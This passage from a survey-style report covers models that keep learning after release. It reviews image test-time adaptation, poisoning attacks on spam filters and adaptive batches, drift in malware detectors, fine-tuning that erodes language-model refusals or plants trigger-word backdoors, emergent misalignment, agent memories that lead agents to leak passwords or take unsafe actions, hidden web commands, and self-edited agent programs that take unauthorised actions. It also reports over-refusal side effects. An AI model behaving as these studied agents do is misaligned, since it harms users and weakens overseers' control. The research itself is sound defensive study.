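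Going back helps only if the stored model is still useful. The network that Press and colleagues used as their source model classifies 76% of undamaged ImageNet photographs correctly and about 1.3% of those in CCC-Hard. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that methods which keep pulling the adapted model towards such a source are "blind anchoring". The remedy it proposes, RMemSafe, multiplies the strength of the pull by

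1 − (entropy of the source model's predictions / highest possible entropy)

On CCC-Hard this factor was about 0.26, which made the pull nearly four times weaker. The pull disappears when the source model is completely uncertain.

The argument is sound, but the experiments give it limited support. Adding RMemSafe to Lim and colleagues' resets reduced the average error on CCC by about one percentage point. Nearly all of that gain came from other additions, such as averaging the predictions for an image and its mirror image, and only 0.04 points came from the adjustable pull. In a second experiment, the researchers added random noise to the source model's parameters. RMemSafe's advantage grew from 0.2 points to 1.2 as the source model got worse, but the factor fell only from 0.84 to 0.78, so the weaker pull can hardly explain the difference.

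RMemSafe also shares Tent's weakness, because entropy measures confidence, not correctness. A source model that is confidently wrong keeps its full influence. RMemSafe lost its advantage when the researchers made a source model confidently predict the wrong categories.

Researchers also disagree about whether resets help when the source model is very poor. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* tested a vision transformer on CCC-Hard and found that ROID was 24.0% accurate without resets and 16.0% accurate with Lim and colleagues' resets. Lim and colleagues had reported 14.3% without resets and 28.1% with them for the same type of network on the same benchmark. Test length may explain part of the difference, because the later study used 50,000 images in each run, compared with 7.5 million in the original benchmark, which gave the model without resets little time to collapse. The resets did help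 a different network whose source model was even worse, so a poor source model does not fully explain the result.

### What damaged photographs can show

Researchers who corrupt images artificially know the correct labels, can adjust the difficulty and can run every method on the same images. This makes benchmarks good at exposing failures. If a method collapses on a stream of slowly changing fog and blur, its developer needs a reason to believe it would keep working over years of use. Success is less informative, because several features of these benchmarks favour adaptation.

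The most important limitation of these benchmarks is that they damage the images without changing the correct answers. A dog photographed in fog is still a dog. The benchmarks therefore contain no concept drift, in which the correct answers themselves change and which a program cannot reliably detect without labels. Most of them also mix the categories evenly and count every mistake as equally bad. In a hospital, where illness may be rare, a model that collapsed into predicting "healthy" for everyone could be right 99% of the time while missing every sick patient.

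The simplest form of adaptation, recomputing μ and σ, also works unusually well on artificial damage. In Sójka and colleagues' tests with batches of 64, it raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 18.0% to 31.4% on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-R, which contains more natural changes, accuracy rose only from 36.2% to 39.6%. On DomainNet-126, where a model trained on photographs has to recognise drawings, paintings and clip art, it fell slightly, from 54.7% to 54.4%. Some methods that learn did improve accuracy on these natural changes. EATA raised it to 61.9% on DomainNet-126, but Tent lowered it to 18.4%.

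The long streams are less varied than their length suggests. Each CCC run draws its 7.5 million images from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, so each photograph appears about 150 times, cropped and damaged in different ways. The hardest levels also don't resemble any sensible use. Lim and colleagues raised accuracy on CCC-Hard from 15% to 22%, which is a large relative improvement, but a company would switch off a system that was wrong four times out of five, as the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts.

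Finally, the benchmarks measure time in images. RoTTA performed worse than its source model after about a million images. A camera that takes one picture a second would reach that number in 12 days, while a hospital department that does 300 scans a day would need nine years. The department would probably replace the model before errors built up that far, but a batch with only one kind of patient could spoil the model's predictions on the first day.

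## Attack experiments on models that learn from their users

The researchers who built those benchmarks damaged the images without aiming for any particular mistake. Some people who send inputs to a working system try to cause a specific mistake, and if the model learns from those inputs, they may be able to change the answers other people get. Locking the model prevents this, but it also lets attackers study an unchanging target for as long as they like. Security researchers have run experiments on both dangers.

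### Poisoning a spam filter

SpamBayes is an email filter that judges new mail using counts of how often each word has appeared in spam and in legitimate messages. The counts change whenever the user trains the filter on recent messages. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controls only 1% of the training messages can make the filter useless. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the attacker does this by sending messages that contain a very large number of words.

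A simplified filter shows why so few messages are enough. Suppose it has learned from 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the word "agenda" appeared in 10 legitimate messages and 1 spam message. The filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail. The attacker then sends 100 messages that all contain "agenda" and thousands of other ordinary words, and the user marks them as spam. The word has now appeared in 101 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, so the filter treats it as a strong sign of spam. The same happens to the other words, so the filter starts to block ordinary mail.

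The user in this example correctly marks the attacker's messages as spam. The attack works even though the labels are correct, because the attacker chose what the spam would contain. Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower version, in which an attacker who knows roughly what a particular email will say can stop the victim from receiving it.

Specialists had disagreed about whether poisoning was a real problem for spam filters. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed the evidence, including a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to spam and found that legitimate mail then made up a larger share of what the filter caught.

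Tools for analysing malicious software have the same weakness because they learn from programs that criminals wrote. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an experiment by Biggio and colleagues on Malheur, a tool that sorts malicious programs into groups by their behaviour. When crafted samples made up 5% of the data, Malheur merged all 40 groups into one.

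### Sharing a batch with an attacker

Most test-time adaptation methods recompute the network's internal means and standard deviations from each batch, so every image in the batch affects how the network treats the others. An attacker can exploit this even though there are no labels to corrupt. Suppose 190 ordinary images average 5 in some channel and an attacker adds 10 images that average 25, which raises the mean to 6. An ordinary image with a value of 5.5 is now below average instead of above it, even though the attacker didn't change that image.

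In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch. For each batch of 200, they picked one ordinary image and one wrong category at random, then added images designed to make the model put the chosen image in that category. The table shows how often the attack succeeded across six adaptation methods.

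| Malicious images per batch | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | 58–81% | not reported |
| 10 (5%) | 93–99% | 23–26% |
| 20 (10%) | 100% | 46–55% |
| 40 (20%) | not reported | 83–93% |

The attack worked best against the simplest method, which recomputes the means and standard deviations and learns nothing. This method had been among the safest on the long benchmarks, but here the harm happens within a single batch. Resetting the model at intervals would not prevent it, because the model gives the wrong answer in the same batch that contains the malicious images.

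An attacker could also make the model less accurate in general. When malicious images made up 10% of each ImageNet-C batch, the simplest method's error rate on the other images rose from 48% to 79%.

These success rates are averages over randomly chosen targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that some targets are much easier than others to attack by poisoning training data. If the same is true of test-time adaptation, a rate of 25% could mean that an attacker nearly always succeeds against a quarter of the images and nearly always fails against the rest.

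Wu and colleagues found two partial defences. They replaced the source model with one whose developers had trained it on deliberately misleading images, and they used a mixture of old and new statistics:

mean used = 0.6 × mean from training + 0.4 × mean of the batch

Together these defenses cut the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C to about 20%. The mixture, which in effect locks part of the model, barely reduced accuracy on damaged images. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker who can add more images may still succeed. Methods that adapt to one image at a time avoid the problem completely but usually perform worse.

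### Attackers who know less

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that few outsiders can see a service's current parameters or its other users' images. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, studied an attacker who can see neither. This attacker can obtain the original model, as anyone can when its developer has published it, but cannot see how it has changed since. The attacker also has to send malicious images while other people are using the service, and cannot query the model repeatedly to refine them.

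The attack by Wu and colleagues, modified to fit these rules, raised Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7% to 26.0%. Su and colleagues then designed two stronger attacks. One uses images that leave the model very uncertain, which cause large updates. The other uses images that the model gets wrong with confidence, which pass a filter for uncertain predictions. The table gives the error rate on ordinary users' images, with the worst result from the seven attacks they compared.

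| Method | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

Under attack, Tent did far worse than a locked model, while CoTTA and ROID lost less than three points. On ImageNet-C, Su and colleagues found that all four methods they tested still made fewer errors under attack than the source model, which was wrong 82% of the time. They conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the risk.

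As a rough estimate, if Tent were under attack for a share s of the time, its average error would be 19.7% + 54.2% × s, which is below the locked model's 43.8% as long as s is less than about 44%. This estimate favours adaptation because it assumes that Tent recovers as soon as an attack ends, although Tent carries its parameters from one batch to the next. It also assumes that ordinary images are always as badly damaged as CIFAR-10-C at its worst level. On clear images the locked model would make few errors, so adaptation would do little to offset the harm from attacks.

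Su and colleagues also added defences one at a time to a method that, like Tent, learns by making its predictions more confident.

| Defences in use | Error, uncertain images | Error, confidently wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip uncertain predictions | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also learn from altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the parameters over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

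Skipping uncertain predictions helped much less against the images that the model misclassified with confidence, which were designed to get past this defence. Altering the copies helped against both kinds of image, probably because small changes to an image disturb the pattern that misleads the model. With all three defences, the error rate was about the same as Tent's without any attack.

### Attackers who prepare for the defence

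*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) keeps the limits on the attacker's knowledge but changes the goal. The attacker wants the model to misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen mark, such as a sticker on an object that other people photograph. The mark alone produced the attacker's chosen answer less than 4% of the time. When the batch also contained malicious images, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases on CIFAR-10-C and 94% on ImageNet-C, averaged over five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark.

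The mix of predicted categories stayed close to normal, so a monitor for sudden surges in one category would probably have missed the attack. The attack would also barely change an average error rate like the one Su and colleagues measured, because few images carry the mark.

Defences did worse here than in the earlier tests. Filters for uncertain predictions failed because the malicious images produced more confident predictions than ordinary ones. Replacing the mean with the median, which a few extreme images should hardly move, still left an attack success rate of about 80%. CoTTA, which averages its parameters over time, initially held the rate to 13%, but the rate rose to 41% after Nguyen and Nguyen made simple changes to the malicious images, such as blurring or cropping. A defence that stops existing attacks may therefore fail once attackers prepare for it.

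Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, test a newer defence that makes several altered copies of each image, discards the version whose features agree least with the rest, and lets the model learn from the combined prediction. They report that it made several adaptation methods more resistant to attack and kept accuracy on ordinary images competitive. But they prepared the malicious images in advance on a different model, so the tests do not show how the defence would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

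### A locked detector as a fixed target

Spammers can also exploit a filter that does not learn. Once they know which words it associates with legitimate mail, they can add those words to every message. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites a finding that a fairly small number of added words could get about half of blocked spam through. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes work by Lowd and Meek, who found in 2005 that frequent retraining reduced the effect of such words. However, retraining also exposes a filter to attacks that exploit its learning.

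According to *Trident* (2026), malware writers often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until no detector flags them. A program that gets past a locked detector will keep getting past it as long as the detector stays locked.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how quickly such detectors lose accuracy. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on the next two years. Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

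F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When Pendlebury and colleagues tested a well-known malware detector on apps from mixed years, as many earlier studies had done, it had an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Mixing the years lets the detector train on close relatives of the malware in the test. When the apps were in date order, its average F1 over the two years was only 0.58, and it caught on average only about 48% of malicious apps. A second detector's score fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

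They then updated the first detector every month, using correct labels for some or all of the new apps.

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1%, chosen as the most uncertain | 709 | 0.71 |
| 5%, chosen as the most uncertain | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| 25%, chosen as the most uncertain | 17,989 | 0.82 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 |

Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate the 709 labels would take about nine days, while labelling every app would take 900 days, longer than the whole test. Most of the gain therefore requires only a modest amount of labelling work. However, the labels came from antivirus programs' verdicts, which take about a year to settle. A company that retrained every month would have to use less reliable verdicts or its own experts.

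### How long updating keeps a detector useful

Later studies cover more years and give a less encouraging picture of updating. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained six types of detector on the 2013 apps and never updated those detectors. They also tested two published methods that update a detector every month using labels for up to 400 new apps. The table gives F1 scores for detectors that examine an app's code and permissions without running it.

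| Test apps from | Never updated | Updated, method of Chen and colleagues | Updated, CADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.28–0.36 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The locked detectors lost more than half their score within about three years. The better updating method kept much more of it, but the other ended up scoring below the locked detectors despite using fresh labels. Attackers were not the only cause of the decline. Kamol and colleagues found that legitimate apps changed more than malicious ones, probably because Android and its development tools were changing. Malicious apps are also more common in the data than in many real settings, which tends to raise F1.

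Even the better method is unreliable. *CITADEL* (2025) tested it on another large collection of Android apps and found that after 2017 it flagged more and more legitimate apps as malicious, though it missed almost no malware. A user would at least notice these false alarms, as nurses noticed the extra sepsis alerts. *MARD* (2026) found that the F1 of a detector updated on selected new apps stayed at about 0.90 from 2017 to 2019, then dropped to 0.71 in 2021.

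The rate of decline depends on the data. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in performance between two Android collections that cover the same period. In *TESSERACT* (2024), a 48-month extension of the original experiment, F1 fell at first and recovered modestly after month 28. Results also vary in other fields. *ADAPT* (2025) found that detectors of malicious Windows programs kept high scores on one benchmark without updates. *DRIFT* (2026) found that detectors of the web addresses that malware automatically generates to contact its operators got worse within one or two years, even when trained on data from as late as 2023.

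Language models may allow a detector to stay locked for longer. *Moirae* (2026) uses them to analyse what an app does when it runs, without training them on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on apps up to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. The comparison is not quite fair, because current language models have almost certainly learned from text written after 2021, including reports on the malware of those years. A model locked in 2016 would not have had this advantage.

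### When each danger is greater

The malware studies and the attack experiments each leave out the main danger that the other examines. Nobody tried to poison the updates in the malware studies, because the apps come from historical records and their developers could not have known which detectors researchers would later train on them. The image attacks target the adaptive models and do not let the attacker craft inputs against the locked one. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied drift and deliberate evasion separately. None of these experiments measures the net risk of a detector whose opponents can both poison its updates and craft inputs to evade it.

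On this evidence, the choice depends partly on who can supply the data. Outsiders cannot normally add records to a hospital's database, so a hospital that refits a model on its own patients faces more risk from drift and bad updates than from poisoning. Poisoning is the greater risk for an image service that puts strangers' pictures in the same batch. The service could avoid much of that risk by adapting separately to each customer's images, so that attackers could harm only themselves, but small customers would then provide too few images for a reliable batch.

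Locking a model does more harm when opponents change quickly. An Android detector that nobody updates may be nearly useless after three years, and even an imperfect update can be a large improvement. Where conditions change slowly, as on the Windows benchmark, an update brings little benefit to outweigh the risk that someone has corrupted it.

Labels from a trusted source make updating much safer. Test-time adaptation has none, which is why a single batch can be enough to mislead it. Labels for only 709 apps recovered about 40% of what the first Android detector had lost. But SpamBayes fails even when every label is right, and an attacker who floods a service with odd-looking apps might also use up its labelers' time. A bank that screens card payments cannot safely lock its model for years, because fraudsters change their methods, or let it learn from each payment unchecked, because fraudsters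 create some of those payments. The bank can retrain on payments whose outcome it has confirmed and test each version before release, but the old model remains a fixed target during the weeks that confirmation takes.

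## Experiments on language models that change after release

Unlike a spam filter, a large language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) does many jobs, so an update meant for one can damage another that nobody thought to test. Developers first train these models to continue text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most experiments on updating them measure whether they still refuse such requests afterward.

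### Changes under an unchanged name

Fine-tuning means training a released model further on new examples. Some companies sell this as a service, where a customer uploads data and receives a customised version. A developer may also retrain its own product without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Software can also adjust a model's parameters while the model is in use.

A system can also adapt by changing the model's input while the parameters stay fixed. A program saves notes about past work and adds the relevant ones to each new request. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, often keep such notes. Some also write new tools for themselves or edit the program that runs them.

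A language model with a memory is locked in the sense that its parameters are fixed, but its answers can change when its notes do. A hospital assistant may answer the same question differently in January and in June, and an inspector who compared its parameters would find no change. The FDA's 2019 paper called an algorithm adaptive if the same inputs could give different outputs. By that definition, the assistant is adaptive if only the question counts as input, and locked if its notes count too.

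### Refusals lost in ordinary training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the effect of fine-tuning on refusals widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models, both now obsolete, on public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 requests that its developer's policy prohibits, and GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade.

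| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models lost some of the effect of their safety training, or that training them to be helpful made them less likely to refuse. Deliberate attacks did much more damage, with ten harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. When the model was trained on the Alpaca data instead, mixing in 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour lowered the rate only to about 20–22%.

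Testing the model again after fine-tuning would reveal the accidental damage, but it can miss sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained a version to give harmful answers only when a request contained certain words. Its answers received the highest harmfulness rating on 4.2% of ordinary test requests and on 63.3% of the same requests with the words added.

Repeated updates can make language models forget earlier training, just as other models do, and the same remedies help. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on three families of small language models and found that the remedies consistently preserved refusals better than ordinary fine-tuning. The best one stored some safety examples with the original model's outputs and trained the updated model to reproduce those outputs.

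Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two parts of that remedy separately. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in six orders. Without a remedy, both models complied with more harmful requests after this training. Adding 500 examples of correct refusals and correct helpful answers to each task's 5,000 training examples cut Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to 51.1 percentage points below its original level. It also raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Mistral refused by 53.4 points. Training Mistral to imitate its original outputs on the same 500 examples changed both rates by only about five points. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the extra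 refusals.

The original Mistral must have complied with more than half of the harmful requests for the rate to fall by 51.1 points. Imitating it therefore preserved a weak safeguard, just as resetting an image classifier to a poor source model restores poor accuracy.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The apparent intention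 behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model went through the training twice. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, misbehaved significantly more both times than a copy trained on secure code. Three others did so once.

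The misbehaviour also came late in training. In the seven runs where it appeared, the models had, on average, learned 93% of the intended task by the last checkpoint without a significant decline. In five of the seven, stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that careful training can avoid the problem. But their stopping rule accepts a model when a test finds no statistically significant decline, and the test could miss a real one. The rule also works only if the developer tests the model on subjects unrelated to the update. A single score may not be enough, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that two fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in different ways.

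### Locked models with growing memories

An agent can become less safe by accumulating memory, without any further training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of programming problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% when given its notes. Instructing it to treat the notes only as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

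They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with another model. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with success. The rating measured the wrong thing, and the resulting feedback loop did not involve any change to the model's parameters.

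*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated this kind of test on 11 newer models. Each test gave the agent a history of actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without and with the history for three of the models.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
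| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

There were only 40 cases across the four fields, and the researchers had designed the histories. The results therefore show that a misleading history can change behaviour, but not how often ordinary work produces such a history. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result shows that the effect is not inevitable, but in 40% of cases in a separate test, the same model reused unsafe tools it had written earlier.

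Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, used more ordinary memories. They simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university, and used real emails from the energy company Enron. In one example, an assistant is asked about a diabetic patient's medication and includes another patient's records in its reply. To separate the effect of memory from changes in the work, they saved copies of the memory at intervals and tested the same 40 requests on each copy. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only when the same model answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

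The violation rate usually rose as the memory grew. In the simulated offices, it reached about 30–50% for designs that search the whole history and stayed at about 10–20% for one that keeps only recent items. Shuffling the history did not remove the trend, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order. The 40 requests had already caused trouble in a trial run. A random sample gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

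Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the same pattern in agents with access to a programmer's computer. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with up to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of unrelated routine notes. The agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none ever flagged the problem.

A monitor that checked the retrieved notes before the office assistants answered caught 97% of the violations at the medical practice and 98% at the university. Judging from its other scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only makes the assistant answer without its notes.

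Stored preferences can mislead an agent too. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes suggesting, for example, that a user was impatient or careful with money, in situations where those traits should not have mattered. The notes worsened the settings the agents chose for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. These are also stress-test rates, because the researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios to expose the fault.

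Memory can also make an agent safer. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the instruction file that governs their behaviour. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each on 30 web pages containing hidden commands meant to trick it. With the rewritten file, 24 of the 120 attacks succeeded, compared with 35 with the original. About a third of the forum's most popular posts discussed safety, which probably explains the improvement. An agent that had read different posts might have become less safe.

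### Agents that edit their own programs

A self-improving agent may pass every test and still depend on an assumption that later becomes false. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, started with a correct program that checked for permission before every protected action. They asked language models to make it more efficient. One way to do this is to save the answer and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed all the initial tests. The researchers then introduced a rule under which someone higher up could withdraw permission without changing that number, so the saved answer could be out of date.

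Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now took unauthorised actions. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended not to complete permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. Every frozen original also remained correct, because it still checked each time. In this experiment, the locked programs handled changed conditions better than the edited ones, although a frozen program that had contained the shortcut from the start would have failed too.

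Repairing programs was easier than getting the repaired versions into use. In another set of 48 runs, the software that chose which program to run relied on scores from before the rule changed. In 22 runs it kept an unsafe program, even though each archive contained a correct one. Rescoring the programs under the new rule fixed all 48 runs on the original test suite, but three were still unsafe on independently written tests.

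Rejecting bad updates was not enough either. If the current program and every proposed replacement fail the tests, keeping the current program leaves a known fault in use. Zhang and colleagues recommend restoring an older version that passes the current tests, or pausing if none does. With full testing, the final programs were correct and still more than 43% cheaper to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

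Outside tests may be needed to determine whether a model that revises itself has improved. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o revised itself through 101 iterations, and a judge blind to which version was newer found no improvement at any of 20 sampled steps. GPT-5.1's changes made it worse more often than better. The models kept using the vocabulary of their original values but may not have behaved accordingly. They accepted changes based on a single conversation. By the calculation for clean tests, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

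*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a more successful case. An agent with 27 billion parameters that acts through a body examined its own record, found a habit that wasted about a third of its steps, and made a small change to its parameters to suppress the habit. It tried and rejected other edits, and the one it kept was still in place several nights later. None of three smaller models kept an edit. The useful result came from measuring how each change affected the agent's work. A good release test does this too, but a test for wasted steps would not detect that a model had stopped refusing requests it should refuse.

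### What a frozen model misses

A language model that never changes lacks information about events, products or rules that appeared after its training. *RADE* (2026) argues that an assistant must reflect a policy that changes next week while keeping the abilities its developers validated last month, and that not all of this should be done by changing the model's parameters. Putting the new policy in the model's notes avoids retraining, but notes also go out of date. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that used an old postal code from its memory even though the current conversation contained the correction.

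Safeguards also need updating, because people keep finding new ways to get around a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues mention that developers continually patch released models against known tricks. If a developer locks both the model and its safeguards, a trick that works once will work for everyone until the next release.

The fastest patch is a new instruction, which does not change the model's parameters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested one on agents that searched for and used public software, using 371 projects that contained hidden malicious code. A warning to treat outside code as potentially unsafe cut the share of these projects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on to use from 86% to 3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's share from 95% to 3%. Doubao Seed 1.8's share fell only from 88% to 83%. In the earlier memory tests, a similar instruction reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses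 in sales from 100% to zero but had no effect in customer service, and it made two other models worse in sales.

A quick safeguard therefore needs to be tested separately on each model. Since all 371 projects were malicious, the experiment also cannot show whether the warning made agents reject good software, the kind of side effect that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found when they strengthened refusals. A faster response is plausibly beneficial, but these experiments do not measure how much harm it prevents.

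### Learning without changing the certified file

Changing a model's parameters normally produces a new file, which the old test reports and approvals don't cover. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to add knowledge without changing the released file. The method relies on the rounding that developers use to make models smaller. A 4-bit model stores each parameter as one of 16 codes, along with a scale shared by a block of parameters. Many slightly different values round to the same code.

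Suppose a stored value is 0.50 and its neighbours are 0.40 and 0.60. Anything between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds back to 0.50. The method confines learning to that interval:

value in use = stored value + room × tanh(z)

Training adjusts z, and the model runs with the original value plus the room times tanh(z). The room is the distance from the original value to the nearer edge of the interval, here 0.05, less a small safety margin. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the value can't leave the interval. If z is 0.7, an original value of 0.50 becomes about 0.53, which rounds back to 0.50. The update is stored in a separate file, and deleting that file restores the released model.

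Liu and colleagues wrote collections of real facts into released versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, which then recalled 83% to 99% of them. The updated models also correctly answered 78% to 88% of the questions about obscure facts that the released versions had got wrong. This shows that the method can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, though the questions tested obscure facts rather than recent ones.

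The space inside the intervals runs out as updates accumulate. In one sequence of six updates to a model with 8 billion parameters, the score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 to 0.376, although the model kept at least 94% of what it had first learned from each earlier update. To make more room, the developer has to round the parameters again, which creates a new file and therefore a new release. Over a full cycle, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points.

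The model's behaviour can change even though the file does not. Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the original validation carries over to the updated model, because small changes to each parameter can add up to a large change in the whole. When they forced an update that had already gone wrong into the intervals, every parameter stayed within its limits and the model was still useless. They also note that the method could in principle store new behaviour as well as facts, and the rounding would not distinguish a helpful change from a lost refusal. The method does offer a reliable way to return to the original model, which shortens the time a bad update stays in use once somebody has noticed it.

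### Approval at a single moment

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that rules for AI rely too heavily on tests of a model before release. Their position paper comes from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. One of several reasons they give is continual learning, in which a model that was safe when tested could become unsafe because someone poisoned its data or because later learning erased its safety training. They note that most current language models are largely static, partly because of forgetting, so this part of the argument concerns future models.

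The fine-tuning results support the mechanism the paper describes, although it includes no experiment on continual learning. The memory results suggest that the problem already exists in another form, since GPT-5.2's behaviour changed while its parameters stayed fixed. Goemans and colleagues treat tools and other additions to a fixed model as a separate weakness of pre-release testing, and propose governing whole systems, along with the companies that supply them and the cloud services that run them.

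They want these measures to complement tests of the model, which remain useful because a weak model limits what any system built on it can do. For continual learning, they suggest monitoring after release, but concede that much depends on how developers implement it. The experiments suggest checking each new version before it replaces the old one, and checking stored notes before they reach the model. A regulator would still have to decide whether its approval covers only the parameter file or also the updates and memory that go with it.

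## Adaptive systems in real use

Researchers chose the hazards in most of the experiments described so far. A few organisations have published some account of what happened when they let systems change themselves in daily use or retrained them on live customer feedback.

### A controller that searched for its own limit

The X-15 was an American research plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, its rocket took it as high as 354,200 feet, and it glided back to land. Moving the tail has almost no effect at the top of the climb, where there is almost no air, but the same movement lower down can throw the plane about violently.

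An electronic controller steadied the plane by moving the tail surfaces in proportion to an error. In simplified form, the rule is

tail movement = gain × (rate of rotation the pilot asked for − actual rate)

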